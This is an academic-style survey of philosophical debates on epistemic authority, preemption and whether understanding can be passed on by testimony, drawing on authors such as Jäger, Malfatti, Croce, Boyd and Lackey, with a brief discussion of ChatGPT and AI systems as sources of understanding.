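They claim that nobody can deliberately and reliably produce understanding without epistemic empathy, though it can happen by luck. Yet they also say that people can improve their systems by reading books or watching documentaries, whose authors have never met them. An author can only write for the kind of reader she expects, so her empathy with most of her actual readers will be shallow. If books reliably help people understand, fairly shallow empathy must often be enough.

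Elgin (2020), in *Replies*, agrees that someone with greater understanding must also grasp an inquirer's interests and abilities to help him. She would not call such a person an authority, because she reserves that word for people with power that comes from an institutional role, such as a professor's power to set deadlines. Her examples of expertise include experienced parents who tell new parents how to soothe a teething baby. Croce also counts sensitivity to a learner's needs among the novice-oriented abilities he describes.

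Matching an answer to a person's puzzlement may not require a mind that empathises. Malfatti (2025), in *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, told ChatGPT 4.0, now several generations old, that she had seen wild flamingos at Lake Constance and that this was weird. ChatGPT replied that the birds might have strayed from their migration route, escaped from captivity, or been released on purpose. Malfatti writes that she would have called a human who answered like this epistemically empathetic, but she does not conclude that the software is. The reply did not mention climate change, so it lacked the link to the caller's existing knowledge that made the ornithologist's answer so helpful.

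Epistemic empathy is not enough to make someone a good authority, since a con man needs it too. Malfatti pairs it with *epistemic care*, a stable disposition to act for the good of another person's thinking because one sees that it matters. She imagines a pupil who memorises isolated facts because all he wants is to win a pub trivia night. A teacher with epistemic care will try to change his goal rather than just supply more facts, perhaps by setting an exam that nobody can pass without understanding the subject.

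### Can a balanced system be false?

Suppose the ornithologist is wrong, and the flamingos escaped from a distant private collection whose owner never tagged them. The caller's beliefs about the birds, the winters and the climate now support one another, but his explanation is false. Jäger and Malfatti accept that balance does not guarantee that a system represents its subject correctly, or even make it probable.

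Baumberger and Brun compare two sixteenth-century astronomers. One follows Copernicus and the other follows Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre. Both are in reflective equilibrium and equally good at using their theories to predict and explain. The Copernican still understands the motion of the planets better because her theory fits the facts better, so understanding must depend on something besides reflective equilibrium.

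According to Baumberger and Brun, Elgin once tied understanding only to the commitments people start with, but in *True Enough* (2017) she argued that a system also needs a connection to the facts. Baumberger and Brun treat this connection as a measure of how well someone understands, not as a condition for understanding at all, so the follower of Ptolemy can understand the planets to some degree.

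This answers the objection, but it means that an authority can improve the balance of someone's system without improving his understanding. Jäger and Malfatti's requirement that the authority be better at handling evidence therefore matters more than their emphasis on balance suggests.

Balance can still be evidence of truth in the right conditions. Elgin's example is a theft with several witnesses. If three witnesses who have never met each pick the same man out of ten photographs, the best explanation is that they saw him. If they were guessing at random, all three would agree only one time in a hundred. If they had talked beforehand, their agreement would be very weak evidence.

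The parts of the ornithologist's explanation fit together well, but the caller heard them all from her, so their fit adds little reason to believe them beyond her word. An explanation gains more support when it fits things that a person has found out for himself. In Malfatti's version of the story, a teacher on a school trip gives her pupil the same explanation and points out that they are wearing shirts in mid-November and that they saw green parrots in the schoolyard the week before. This is a better way to teach, but the parrots are a poor choice of evidence. Most wild parrots in European cities descend from escaped or released pets, so they fit the pupil's guess about an escape at least as well as the teacher's explanation.

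### Useful falsehoods

An authority may also deliberately let a learner accept something false. Jäger and Malfatti describe a young child who says that humans evolved from hairy creatures that climbed trees, and points to pictures of chimpanzees and gorillas. An adult asks whether the child means great apes. The child says yes, and the adult answers, "Very well, something like that!" Jäger and Malfatti think the child now understands evolution better, because it has learned the name of an important category. Whether the adult has *passed on* understanding is a further question, since he does not believe what the child now believes.

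Elgin calls such statements "felicitous falsehoods" and thinks science depends on them. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, relates the pressure p, volume V and temperature T of an amount n of gas, with R as a constant. It describes a gas whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another, and no such gas exists. Physicists still use the law because for many purposes the difference from real gases does not matter.

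Elgin says that physicists *accept* these falsehoods, which means they are willing and able to reason with them when trying to find something out. She does not want anyone to believe them. Physicists can accept one model that treats the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid and another that gives it a rigid shell, although believing both would be contradictory. Adding detail to make a model more accurate can also hide the pattern it was meant to bring out. Elgin writes in *Models in Scientific Understanding* that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealised models to understand how fluids behave.

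Ross agrees that falsehoods are useful but denies that they are ever part of what someone understands. He imagines a man from Espoo who tells a London bartender that he is from Helsinki, the larger city next door. The bartender can infer that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters, which she probably could not have done if he had said Espoo. Similarly, a child who hears that humans descended from apes will usually learn several truths, including that humans have non-human ancestors.

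Ross has two arguments that these truths make up all of the child's understanding. The first compares two children who both believe that humans descended from apes. One thinks the change was gradual, while the other thinks there were apes one evening and humans the next morning. The child who thinks it was gradual understands evolution better, although both hold the same false belief. The second argument compares two children who already believe all the relevant truths. One of them also comes to believe that humans descended from apes, but infers no further truths from it. Her understanding does not seem to improve.

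He makes the same point about a scientific model of crows on an island in British Columbia, which open whelks by dropping them from about five metres. The model shows that this height is a good compromise between the energy the crows spend on flying and the chance that the shell will break. It treats all flight as horizontal to keep the calculation simple. A reader who didn't notice this simplification would still learn why the crows do not fly higher.

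Elgin had already answered other critics, who argued that scientists extract truths from their models and leave the falsehoods behind. She replied that scientists may have no other way to reach those truths, and no reason to believe them once they discard the model. "We understand in terms of our models, not despite them," she wrote. This is a good argument that scientists need models. But astronomers needed telescopes to discover Jupiter's moons, and the telescope is not part of what they understand about the moons. Elgin would probably say that a model is different because people think with it, which seems right for working physicists.

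Elgin's answer works less well for children. She says that people should know whether they are accepting something as true or as a useful falsehood. A physicist knows that the gas law is a useful falsehood, but an eight-year-old believes that humans descended from apes. On Ross's account, the child is still better off because she can learn truths from a false sentence without knowing that it is false.

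On his account, teachers also have to find out what each child made of an explanation. A child who thinks that apes turned into humans overnight may have heard exactly the same sentence as a child who thinks it happened gradually. And when a pupil asks why there are still apes if humans came from them, the teacher needs to replace that simplification with the explanation that humans and today's apes share a common ancestor.

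## Can understanding be passed on by telling?

A teacher can give a pupil a better explanation of evolution, but she cannot make sense of it for him. Many philosophers think this is a basic difference between understanding and knowledge. If a neighbour who knows that the train drivers are on strike tells you so, you normally come to know it too, just by believing her. Philosophers call this the *transmission* of knowledge by testimony, which here simply means telling. But if she also tells you why the drivers are striking, you may believe every word and still not understand why.

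Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, uses "pessimism" for the view that telling cannot transmit understanding the way it transmits knowledge. Pessimists accept that people learn from explanations, but think that an explanation can at best prepare a listener to reach understanding for himself. Hazlett finds an early version of this view in Plato's *Theaetetus*, where Socrates describes a jury that reaches the right verdict from hearsay about something only an eyewitness could know. The jurors still lack *epistēmē*, a word that many translators render as "understanding".

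If the pessimists are right, Jäger and Malfatti may seem to have given epistemic authorities an impossible job.

### The case for pessimism

Zagzebski thinks people should often believe what an authority believes, but she is pessimistic about passing on understanding by telling. Kenneth Boyd, in *Testifying Understanding* (2017), quotes her view that one person can give another understanding only indirectly, as when a good teacher recreates the conditions that produce it and hopes the student will acquire it too. Her reason is that understanding involves grasping how parts relate to one another and perhaps to a whole. She wrote in 2008 that "the person's own mind has to do the 'work' of understanding."

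She had also argued that what a person understands is not a single proposition (something that can be true or false, such as that it is raining). People often represent what they understand with maps, graphs or models. A visitor to London could learn from a friend which stations each Underground line serves and still not see how to cross the city until he looked at the map. If telling can convey only propositions, it seems unable to convey this kind of understanding.

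Hazlett replies that needing a picture does not make understanding special, because some ordinary knowledge is just as hard to put into sentences. He knows exactly where Traverse City is, but he can tell you only by pointing to a spot on his hand, because that part of Michigan is shaped like a mitten. He can still pass this knowledge on. People also explain things with comparisons and by answering questions, and Hazlett sees no good reason to exclude this from testimony.

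Alison Hills gives a more detailed account of the work that listeners have to do. She holds that when you grasp how a fact is related to its explanation, "you have that relationship under your control". Boyd quotes her list of six abilities that come with understanding why something is so. Someone who understands that a house burned down because of faulty wiring can:

- follow another person's explanation of why it burned down
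- explain this in her own words
- infer from the state of the wiring that a fire was likely
- draw the matching conclusion in a similar case, such as a car with a frayed cable
- work back from the fire to the wiring as the right explanation
- work back in the same way from a similar fire to its cause

Hills concludes that testimony is not usually a good way to acquire understanding, because telling people things does not normally give them abilities. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, illustrates this with penalty kicks. A player on the bench can listen to all your advice and trust you completely, but he will not learn to score until he gets up and kicks the ball.

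Duncan Pritchard, who devised the case of the child and the faulty wiring, thinks that understanding requires a "strong" achievement, a success in which someone either overcomes a significant obstacle or uses a significant level of ability. He contrasts this with an example from Jennifer Lackey, in which a tourist named Jenny gets off a train in Chicago and asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower. Jenny now knows the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Boyd notes that Pritchard does not explicitly argue for pessimism, but his view suggests an argument for it. Nobody can make a strong achievement on your behalf, and believing a passer-by is not one.

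### When making sense of the words is enough

Boyd divides understanding into information and grasping. He agrees that a speaker can supply only the information, but argues that in easy cases the listener does all the necessary grasping just by making sense of the words.

One of his easy cases is the early video game Pong, in which players use paddles to knock a small square back and forth. Someone tells you to move the paddle to hit the square. If you have ever seen a video game and you follow the sentence, you now understand how to play without having to work out anything else. You had to process what you heard, but gaining knowledge requires that too. A person who did not know what a paddle was could not learn any facts about paddles from the sentence either.

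His hard case is understanding why Russell's paradox is a reason to reject naive set theory. This theory allows a set for any description, such as the set of all cats. The set of all cats is not a cat, so it is not a member of itself. The theory also allows the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If that set is a member of itself, then it is not, and if it is not, then it is, so the theory contradicts itself.

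A layperson can follow these sentences and agree that something has gone wrong, but still may wonder why mathematicians don't just leave out the one troublesome set. To understand why, he has to see that the theory's own principle guarantees that the set exists, so they can't remove the set and keep the principle. Boyd argues that, beyond hearing the proof, the listener must grasp how its parts relate to one another and to the wider debate.

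How hard something is to understand also depends on the listener. Baseball pitchers sometimes deliberately let a strong batter walk to first base so they can face a weaker one next. A fan who knows the game but has never seen this can understand it from that one sentence. Boyd says the fan fits the new information into a web of relationships she already grasps. Her friend who has never watched baseball might need an hour to understand the same thing.

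Pritchard could object that none of this is a strong achievement, so it is not understanding. Boyd answers with Pritchard's own example of the golfer Tiger Woods, who easily sinks a long putt. Pritchard counts the putt as a strong achievement despite its ease, and Boyd adds that Woods overcame the obstacles years ago, when he developed the skill. An expert who immediately understands a new result in her field has likewise already done the hard work. So even if learning to play Pong is too trivial to count, people with enough background can gain understanding from what others tell them.

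A pessimist can object to this reply that if the expert's understanding is her own achievement, as the putt is Woods's, then she produced it herself from information that someone gave her. Boyd would answer that the same is true of knowledge, since nobody can form your beliefs for you either. He also avoids the word "transmit" and speaks of *acquiring* understanding through testimony, which is easier to defend.

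The faulty wiring case gives pessimists less support than it seems to. Malfatti (2019), in *On Understanding and Testimony*, points out that a five-year-old may not know what "faulty wiring" means. If she doesn't, it is doubtful that she even knows that faulty wiring caused the fire, so the case does not show that knowledge is easier to pass on than understanding.

An adult makes a better test. Suppose a man knows what wiring is but thinks that a faulty wire just stops working. When he is told that faulty wiring caused the fire, he understands the sentence and believes it, but he can't see how the fire started. Pritchard's contrast between knowing why and understanding why therefore applies to him. Then an electrician tells him that a loose connection can get hot enough to set fire to the wood around it. He already knows what heat does to dry wood, so being told this second fact is enough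 for him to understand how the fire started.

### Do abilities have to come from practice?

Hazlett agrees that someone who understands has abilities like those on Hills's list, but he denies that understanding consists in them. On his view, the abilities are consequences of understanding, so you can explain climate change well *because* you understand it. Someone might be able to transmit a state even if nobody can transmit its consequences. For example, if you know that Grant won at Vicksburg, you can draw obvious conclusions from it. No one transmitted that ability to you, but you may well have learned the fact from a historian.

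He also doubts that abilities always require practice. The chef Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well done a steak is by comparing it with the muscle under their own thumb. When the thumb lightly touches the index finger, the muscle feels like rare meat. It gets firmer with each finger, and at the little finger it feels like well-done meat. Someone who hears this can test a steak correctly the first time.

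Hazlett's reply works well against the claim that transmission is impossible. But a pessimist can still point out that you usually gain the abilities that come with knowing a fact as soon as you believe it, while you often don't gain the abilities that come with understanding that quickly. Malfatti's explanation is that you have to fit a new fact into the rest of what you accept, which can mean revising other beliefs.

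She imagines a pupil who wants to understand why the French beheaded Louis XVI in 1793. His teacher says that a court sentenced the king to death after a regular trial. The pupil believes this explanation, but he also believes that Louis had absolute power and stood above the law, so he is now puzzled about how any court could try him. He also needs to hear that the revolutionaries had already abolished the monarchy, and then he has to give up his belief that the king was all-powerful.

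Malfatti thinks this is why it is usually easy to gain knowledge from others but hard to gain understanding. On her account the difference is one of degree, and the pupil can learn what he needs from a teacher with epistemic empathy.

### Who deserves the credit?

In *Do We Deserve Credit for Everything We Understand?* (2021), Malfatti says that understanding is often more like Fabio Grosso's goal in the semi-final of the 2006 World Cup than like a winning shot in tennis, which belongs to one player. Andrea Pirlo dribbled past several German players and made a pass to Grosso that hardly anyone else could have made, and Grosso scored. Malfatti says that Pritchard treats understanding like the tennis shot.

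Malfatti's main example borrows Sherlock Holmes. Someone has strangled a woman and pushed her body up a chimney, and her flat is locked from the inside. Holmes works out that an escaped orangutan came in through the window, and he explains this to Watson. Watson follows the theory and sees how it accounts for everything at the scene. But he has not considered rival explanations, and he trusts Holmes that this one is the best. Malfatti thinks Watson understands the death and Holmes deserves most of the credit.

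Watson also continues to depend on Holmes. If a detective from Scotland Yard suggested that a burglar did it, Watson could not say why Holmes had ruled this out. He is like a theatregoer seated behind a pillar, who knows that Othello has just killed Desdemona only because his neighbour can see the stage and tells him.

Not everyone would agree that Watson understands. Boyd quotes Kareem Khalifa's proposal that grasping an explanation means being able to judge reliably, from the evidence, which possible explanation is correct, and Watson cannot do this. Jäger, who measures understanding by how well a person appreciates the weight of the available reasons, would presumably say that Watson understands how the orangutan theory works better than he understands the case for it.

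That seems the best description of Watson. Malfatti still has a good answer to Pritchard, since a person can understand something mainly because of another person's work. It does not refute Zagzebski, though, because Malfatti herself says that Watson has to understand the theory and that nobody else can do this for him.

### Does trust get in the way?

Malfatti (2020), in *Can Testimony Transmit Understanding?*, identifies three standard arguments for pessimism and thinks that all of them can be resisted. One appeals to the effort that understanding takes, another to grasping, and the third to trust. According to the third, taking someone's word for something means letting them settle the matter, but understanding it requires seeing it for yourself, so the more you see, the less there seems to be left to trust them about.

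*Trust and the epistemic goods* applies this to a patient who trusts her doctor that vaccines are safe. She seems to have given up trying to understand why they are safe, because if she had made up her own mind, she would not need to trust the doctor. The article answers that people understand things using theories and other representations, and that there is more than one kind of trust. Watson can combine trust with understanding because he trusts Holmes that a theory is the best one, and uses it himself to make sense of the crime.

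In *Understanding by Testimony*, Gilbertson (2020) replied to Malfatti that one of the arguments she criticised has a stronger version that avoids her objection. He thinks this version also fails, and that the way it fails suggests that trust is not the obstacle to transmitting understanding. Malfatti had only tried to remove reasons for pessimism, so Gilbertson added a positive argument that understanding can be transmitted. But he thinks a puzzle about such transmission remains.

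Hazlett approaches the question through three marks of taking someone's word. Suppose a historian tells you that Grant was drunk at Cold Harbor, and you take her word for it. You would drop the belief if you found out that she was not a real historian. If someone asks you for evidence, you may refer him to her. If the claim turns out to be false, you are entitled to blame her. Hazlett argues that all three marks are sometimes present when people come to understand something from an explanation. He concludes that none of the five arguments for pessimism he examines succeeds and that there is room for understanding by testimony.

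His marks fit some parts of an explanation better than others. If the electrician turns out to be a fraud who never inspected the house, the man should stop believing that a loose connection caused the fire, and he can blame the electrician for misleading him. He should also check whether loose connections get hot. But he has no reason to doubt that something hot enough would set fire to dry wood, because he did not learn that from the electrician.

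Hazlett says that listeners may also refer questions about the connections themselves back to the speaker. Watson's case shows that this is true for some connections. But a listener who did it for *every* connection would be no better off than the patient who held three facts about vaccines without connecting them. So understanding can rest largely, but not entirely, on testimony.

### Passing on what you don't have

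The word "transmission" suggests that the speaker already has what the listener gets. Malfatti describes a teacher, Lilith, who lacks what her pupils get from her. Lilith's school asks her to teach a seminar on climate change. She reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, learns how greenhouse gases warm the planet, and explains this clearly. She can answer her pupils' questions and point out a retreating glacier on a school trip. But she privately thinks the warming is natural and will reverse itself.

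Malfatti says that Lilith understands the *theory* of human-caused climate change but not climate change itself, because she rejects the best explanation of it without being able to say what is wrong with it. Her pupils don't know about her private views. They understand the theory and also believe it, so they come to understand climate change even though their teacher does not.

Lilith seems to violate the principle that if you come to understand something solely through another person's testimony, that person must understand it too. In *Counter-closure principles in the age of complex software systems*, Baggio discusses this principle and asks whether principles like it should stop us from treating AI systems as sources of understanding, given that the systems may not understand anything themselves.

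One could object that the climate scientists whose reports Lilith read do understand climate change, so the chain started with people who understood it. Lilith's case still shows that a speaker helps listeners by grasping the explanation, and that she does not have to believe it.

### Copying first and checking later

In the examples so far, people gain understanding in a single conversation. Walters (2025), in *Transmitting Understanding*, compares gaining understanding with the way culture spreads. Anthropologists disagree about whether people mostly imitate one another or mostly transform what they pick up. On the second view, each person rebuilds an idea in her own mind, and ideas gradually change into forms that are easy to remember and use.

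Walters thinks that both processes help transmit understanding, and she adds "delayed epistemic vigilance". Epistemic vigilance is the checking that protects people from mistaken or dishonest informants. If this checking can come later, a learner need not do all the work at once or alone, because a community can share it. Walters argues that the process has three stages with different features, which explain why philosophers have had such different intuitions about it.

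A medical student, for example, might first repeat her professor's explanation of heart failure almost word for word. Months later she might put it in her own terms, and eventually notice a patient it does not fit. Someone who met her in the first week would say she had only copied the words, while someone who met her at the end of the year would say she had worked it out for herself. If Walters is right, both could be describing parts of one transmission.

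This is a plausible picture of how people learn difficult subjects, which Boyd's easy cases leave out. But a student who copies an explanation, planning to check it later, may never do so, and a wrong explanation can spread in the meantime.

### Explanations that users can barely follow

In her 2025 article on ChatGPT and education, Malfatti assumes, without arguing for it, that understanding something takes more than knowing the correct explanation. She points out that otherwise the question of whether software could give people understanding would have a trivial answer. A program that reliably gave accurate answers to why-questions would do it, as long as people believed the answers.

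Baggio credits Malfatti with the point and uses it to object that knowing an explanation isn't enough for understanding. If it were, people would understand something whenever they believed a reliable program's explanation, even one so complex that they could barely follow it.

The strength of the objection depends on what "barely" means. Imagine a program that explains in two hundred steps why a bridge cracked. If the user cannot follow the sentences at all, she believes only that whatever the program wrote is true. As Hazlett notes in another context, this is different from believing the explanation itself, so it is doubtful that she knows the explanation.

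A more revealing case is a user who follows every step as she reads it but never sees how the steps fit together. She can correctly report that the bridge cracked because of what the two hundred steps describe, but she has no idea whether a thicker beam would have prevented it. She has the explanation but lacks most of the abilities on Hills's list. Defenders of explanation-based accounts can reply that they never meant that kind of knowledge. Khalifa, whom Baggio counts as an opponent, also says that grasping an explanation involves evaluating it, and this user has only accepted one.

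So a person can have a correct explanation without understanding what it explains. A professor who read out the same two hundred steps would do no better than the program, so the bridge example doesn't show that software cannot help people understand. If the program answered a simpler question in two clear sentences, Boyd's argument would apply to it just as it does to a human speaker.

### What an authority has to be able to do

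Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that the listener must do some work. Boyd, Malfatti and Zagzebski all say that a speaker cannot do the grasping for someone else. They disagree about whether to call it transmission when the listener's work is slight, or when most of the credit belongs to the speaker. Malfatti and Findl, in *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, argue that understanding can be transmitted, but under significantly different conditions from knowledge. Pessimists could accept much of this, since they deny only that understanding is transmitted in the same way as knowledge. Tanigawa (2025), in *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?*, defends pessimism against its critics.

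The answer also depends on what understanding is. John Greco asks why testimony could not transmit understanding if it can transmit knowledge and understanding is a kind of knowledge. In reply to a similar argument, Boyd says that some kinds of knowledge may be impossible to transmit, so one would still have to look at what is special about understanding. Croce (2020), in *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity*, advises philosophers to stop using claims about transmission to support their favourite theories of moral understanding.

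Jäger and Malfatti can leave this dispute unsettled, because their view requires only that an authority can deliberately help people understand, and do so more reliably than luck would allow. Even Zagzebski, a pessimist in this dispute, describes a good teacher who does this to some extent by recreating the right conditions for her students. Finding out how often experts succeed with laypeople requires experiments, however "transmit" is defined.

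Their account does need listeners to have some work to do, which nearly everyone accepts. Otherwise an authority could give them understanding just by announcing her conclusions, and belief transfer would be enough. Because listeners have this work to do, it matters whether she makes it easier. Boyd's easy cases are useful here even to someone who rejects his conclusion (Croce uses them to defend preemption). They show that how hard something is to understand depends partly on what the listener already grasps. An authority can change that, as the electrician did when he mentioned the heat.

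## Is helping people understand the whole of epistemic authority or one kind of it?

An electrician who explains why a wire started a fire helps his customer understand the fire. If the customer asks only whether it is safe to turn the power back on, a true "no" may be all he needs. Croce thinks the electrician can act as an epistemic authority in both cases, because an authority responds to what a person needs, which is sometimes a true belief and sometimes understanding. On his view, then, helping people understand is one kind of epistemic authority.

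Croce defends this answer with three claims, which put him between Zagzebski and Jäger:

- Zagzebski wrote about authorities who give people true beliefs, but her account can also cover authorities who give them understanding.
- Preemption survives in a weak form, for understanding as well as for belief.
- Socratic authority is a special case of epistemic authority, not a rival account of it.

### Widening Zagzebski's account

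Croce replaces "the truth" with "a better understanding" in Zagzebski's first condition for believing an authority. On his version, you should treat someone as an authority on a subject if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to understand it better by believing what she believes than by working it out yourself. By "better" he means broader, deeper or more significant.

His example is a history professor who mentions Iraq's oil wells to a student. She is an authority for the student because she can fit what he believes into a larger story about the war and shares that story with him, even though she doesn't correct any of his beliefs.

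The extension seems right, but the wording follows Zagzebski too closely. The student could believe everything his professor believes about the war and still not understand it if he never connected those beliefs. Croce also describes the student as trusting the professor, which is better because trusting a teacher can include thinking through her explanations.

### When should her understanding replace yours?

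Croce accepts a limited form of preemption for beliefs and a parallel thesis about understanding. He holds that, in some circumstances, the fact that an authority understands a subject in a certain way is a reason to accept her understanding, and that it replaces your previous understanding instead of adding to it.

He adds that for this to be rational, the authority's understanding must be better than yours in at least one of breadth, depth and significance, and worse in none.

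Suppose a child correctly believes that fish breathe, but thinks they do it by surfacing once a day, at night, when nobody can see and catch them. His grandmother, who is not a zoologist, gives him a more reasonable explanation. Her understanding is better than his in all three dimensions, so Croce thinks the child should replace his understanding with hers. The history student should do the same with his professor's account, because it is broader than his own and already contains everything he knew.

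In another of Croce's examples, a philosophy student should not replace his own understanding with his professor's. He has studied two traditional theories about believing what other people say. Reductionists hold that you need independent reasons to trust a speaker, such as her past record, while non-reductionists hold that you may trust her unless you have reason to doubt her. His professor also knows about recent hybrid theories, so her understanding is broader. But he has studied the two older theories so thoroughly that his understanding of them is deeper and more significant than hers. He does better to build on his own understanding, because if he adopted hers, he would learn about the hybrid theories without connecting them to the details he has mastered.

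The professor is still an authority for this student, since he can expect to understand the subject better by learning from her. Croce therefore cannot agree with Zagzebski that preemption is part of what it means to treat someone as an authority. This puts him close to moderate critics of preemption such as Jäger. They disagree mainly over whether preemption can also work for understanding.

### Is there anything to preempt besides beliefs?

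Croce relies here on Boyd's distinction between information and grasping. The child has to do the grasping himself, but he can accept the information about fish because it comes from his grandmother.

If so, the child takes several ordinary beliefs on trust, namely that fish have gills, that water flows over the gills, and that the gills take oxygen from the water. He has to see for himself how these facts explain breathing. "Preempting understanding" then seems to mean preempting several beliefs at once, after which the child has to grasp something on his own.

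The child may not be preempting at all. Croce says the grandmother persuades the child, and her explanation only has to fit better with other true beliefs, for example about gills. If the child accepts it because it fits better, he is comparing two explanations and choosing the stronger one. He could do the same with an explanation from a stranger.

The thesis still contains some useful advice about when to repair an account and when to start again. The child could have kept his theory and added gills, so that fish used their gills by day and came up for air at night. That would be worse than dropping the theory. Zagzebski's original thesis concerns one belief at a time, so it does not address this choice.

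But the test is too coarse. Suppose the child got his idea from seeing goldfish gulp at the surface of a pond early one summer morning. Ponds can run short of oxygen overnight, and fish then come up because the water at the top holds more of it. His grandmother may know about gills but never have noticed fish doing this. Her understanding is still better overall, so by Croce's test the child should let it replace his. He would then stop using a good observation, even though he could keep it and use her account to explain it.

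When the authority and the learner agree, Croce requires the authority to have all the learner's information. The goldfish example suggests that he should also require this when they disagree. Preemption would then be appropriate much less often, because many mistaken theories start from something a person really saw.

Hauswald (2021) argues in *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* that some weakened forms of preemption cannot explain how a layperson could rationally go on disagreeing with an authority. Croce's version seems open to this objection. He thinks you should adopt the authority's view when you disagree with her, and that if you discover she is wrong, you should start to wonder whether she is an authority. This makes it hard to explain how a patient could rationally think his doctor is excellent but wrong about his knee.

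### Questions leave nothing to preempt

In another example, the same grandmother and grandson are looking at a huge yacht. The boy decides that fish see the shadows of boats and then hold the boats up. She asks how many fish are holding up the yacht, and he says there must be hundreds. She asks why no fishermen are trying to catch them, and the boy is no longer sure what to think. She then asks whether fish also hold him up when he lies in the water. He says no, it's just the water that makes him float.

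The grandmother has not told the boy anything about boats, so he has no statement of hers to adopt in place of his own reasons. Croce concludes that no version of preemption applies to Socratic authority. The boy does not have to think that she knows more about boats than he does. He could still defer to her if he had noticed that she asks questions like these only when he is wrong. He might then give up his theory for that reason, and he would be relying on her opinion.

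According to Croce, Socratic authority cannot be the whole of epistemic authority. If it were, the grandmother would be an authority about boats but not about fish, because she explained things about fish directly. Doctors who give people true beliefs but lack Socrates' skill with questions would not be authorities either. We would then have trouble explaining why a doctor's word gives us a stronger reason than the word of someone no better placed than we are.

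The objection about the fish relies on a requirement that isn't in Jäger's definition. He requires an authority to be able to communicate her insights, which she can do by explaining as well as by asking questions. The ornithologist at Lake Constance answered her caller directly, and Jäger and Malfatti still use her as an example of an authority who advances understanding. The doctor's word could count for more simply because she is more reliable, whether or not we call her an authority.

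Jäger's handbook chapter removes most of this dispute. His definition of a recognised authority there covers whatever good a person is seeking, including true belief, and he presents Socratic authority as an illustration of one model. He and Croce therefore agree that helping people understand is only one kind of epistemic authority.

### Two kinds of authority and a supreme one

Croce distinguishes authorities by their virtues. *Novice-oriented abilities* are the virtues that help someone deal well with people who depend on her for knowledge. The easiest on his list is sensitivity to what a person needs. The list also includes intellectual generosity, intellectual empathy, and sensitivity to a person's "epistemic resources", such as what he already knows and can follow. The hardest is *maieutic* ability, the skill of helping people reach an answer through questions.

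An *authority of belief* is more conscientious than the person who relies on her, is considered an authority by him, and is sensitive to his needs and acts accordingly. An *authority of understanding* meets the same requirements and also makes extensive use of novice-oriented abilities in general.

Suppose a man asks a pharmacist whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure pills. She sees that he is in a hurry and tells him to choose something else, which makes her an authority of belief. If he asks why, and she works out that he thinks painkillers act only where it hurts, she can explain that ibuprofen also affects the kidneys, which help control blood pressure. She is then acting more like an authority of understanding. Croce places the two roles on a spectrum, and an authority moves closer to the second the more she helps someone settle a matter for himself.

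Neither definition requires the authority to *understand* the subject better than the person she helps. A patient and empathetic parent who is conscientious about biology, but has only memorised an explanation of photosynthesis, could qualify as an authority of understanding. Malfatti's climate teacher Lilith, by contrast, grasped the theory she taught, though she did not believe it. Croce would presumably accept adding this requirement, since his reason for relying on such an authority is that she understands the subject better than you do.

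Croce places the *supreme epistemic authority* at the top. She has more accurate information than most people and uses both novice-oriented and research-oriented abilities extensively. She also has the wisdom to know when to give someone an answer and when to guide him towards one. He considers her superior even to a Socratic authority who always refuses to give the answer. A child about to eat a poisonous mushroom, for example, needs someone to tell him to stop before asking him how to recognise it.

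Croce's *Epistemic Paternalism and the Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* describes the opposite mistake. A famous but absent-minded mathematician, Professor Everyt Solved, advises a young colleague called Joseph to work through an old problem as if nobody had solved it, so that he will fully understand its structure. A week later she finds him working on it and immediately tells him the solution. Joseph already knows the solution, so she gives him no new true belief, and she interrupts the work that was supposed to help him understand the problem.

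Croce treats the grandmother as an example of wisdom because she explained about the fish and asked questions about the boats. She knows too little zoology to meet his definition of a supreme authority, so a person can evidently have this wisdom without being an expert. Croce does not say how she chooses between telling and asking, but his examples suggest that she asks when the boy can draw on his own experience and tells him when he cannot. The boy had floated in water himself, so her questions could lead him to something he already knew, but he had no similar experience of breathing through gills. Even with boats, someone will eventually have to tell him that a floating boat pushes aside its own weight in water, because he is unlikely to work that out unaided.

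### The expert as an adviser

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Jennifer Lackey rejects preemption altogether. She contrasts two models of an expert. An expert-as-authority gives people preemptive reasons, while an expert-as-adviser always gives them evidence to weigh along with everything else they know. She thinks we should treat every expert as an adviser. Jurors already treat expert witnesses this way. The prosecution and the defence often call experts who disagree, and the jurors have to evaluate all the evidence together. Lackey uses "authority" only for someone who gives preemptive reasons, but an adviser who is much better placed than you would still be an epistemic authority in the wider sense.

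One of Lackey's arguments concerns outrageous claims. Suppose a woman regards her pastor as an authority on morality, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. Zagzebski would say that this claim can give her reason to stop regarding him as an authority. Lackey replies that the claim seems outrageous to her only because of what else she knows about women and men, and under preemption she may not use that knowledge. If she may use it to judge the pastor, then she is weighing his word against her own reasons.

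Lackey also argues that preemption makes it rational for members of cults and racist groups to hold their beliefs, because they may conscientiously judge that their leaders know best. Jäger answers that a cult leader is not an authority under accounts that require real superiority, because he is not better placed to get the truth.

Zagzebski supports preemption with experiments in which a light flashes green 75 percent of the time and otherwise red. People tend to guess green about 75 percent of the time, so they are right only about 62 percent of the time if their guesses don't track the pattern. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. She infers that we should follow a better-placed person every time. Lackey points out that people could match the rats by giving an authority's word so much weight that it always outweighs their own reasons. They could do even better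 by following her except when they *know* she is wrong, which requires using their own reasons.

On this model, helping people understand is part of being a good expert in general. Advisers do not ask people just to take their word, so it helps if they give reasons, answer questions and notice what is puzzling someone. Lackey thinks this makes advisers far more likely to help people understand. She still requires experts to be somewhat reliable, since someone who is wrong about everything is not an expert, however well they explain themselves.

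Lackey's example of an oncologist called Matilda challenges Croce's idea of an authority of belief. A colleague who reviewed a patient's scans while Matilda was away tells her that the patient has pancreatic cancer. She knows nothing else about the results. If she gives the patient this diagnosis, she tells him something true that she knows, but she can't tell him what the scans showed or why they rule out something less serious. Lackey thinks she should not simply assert the diagnosis as his doctor, because an expert has to be able to answer questions about her judgment.

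Matilda may well meet Croce's definition of an authority of belief, provided she sees that the patient needs a diagnosis. Croce could reply that real sensitivity to the patient's needs would include expecting the patient's questions. That seems right, but it means that even someone whose job is to supply true beliefs will often need to understand why they are true.

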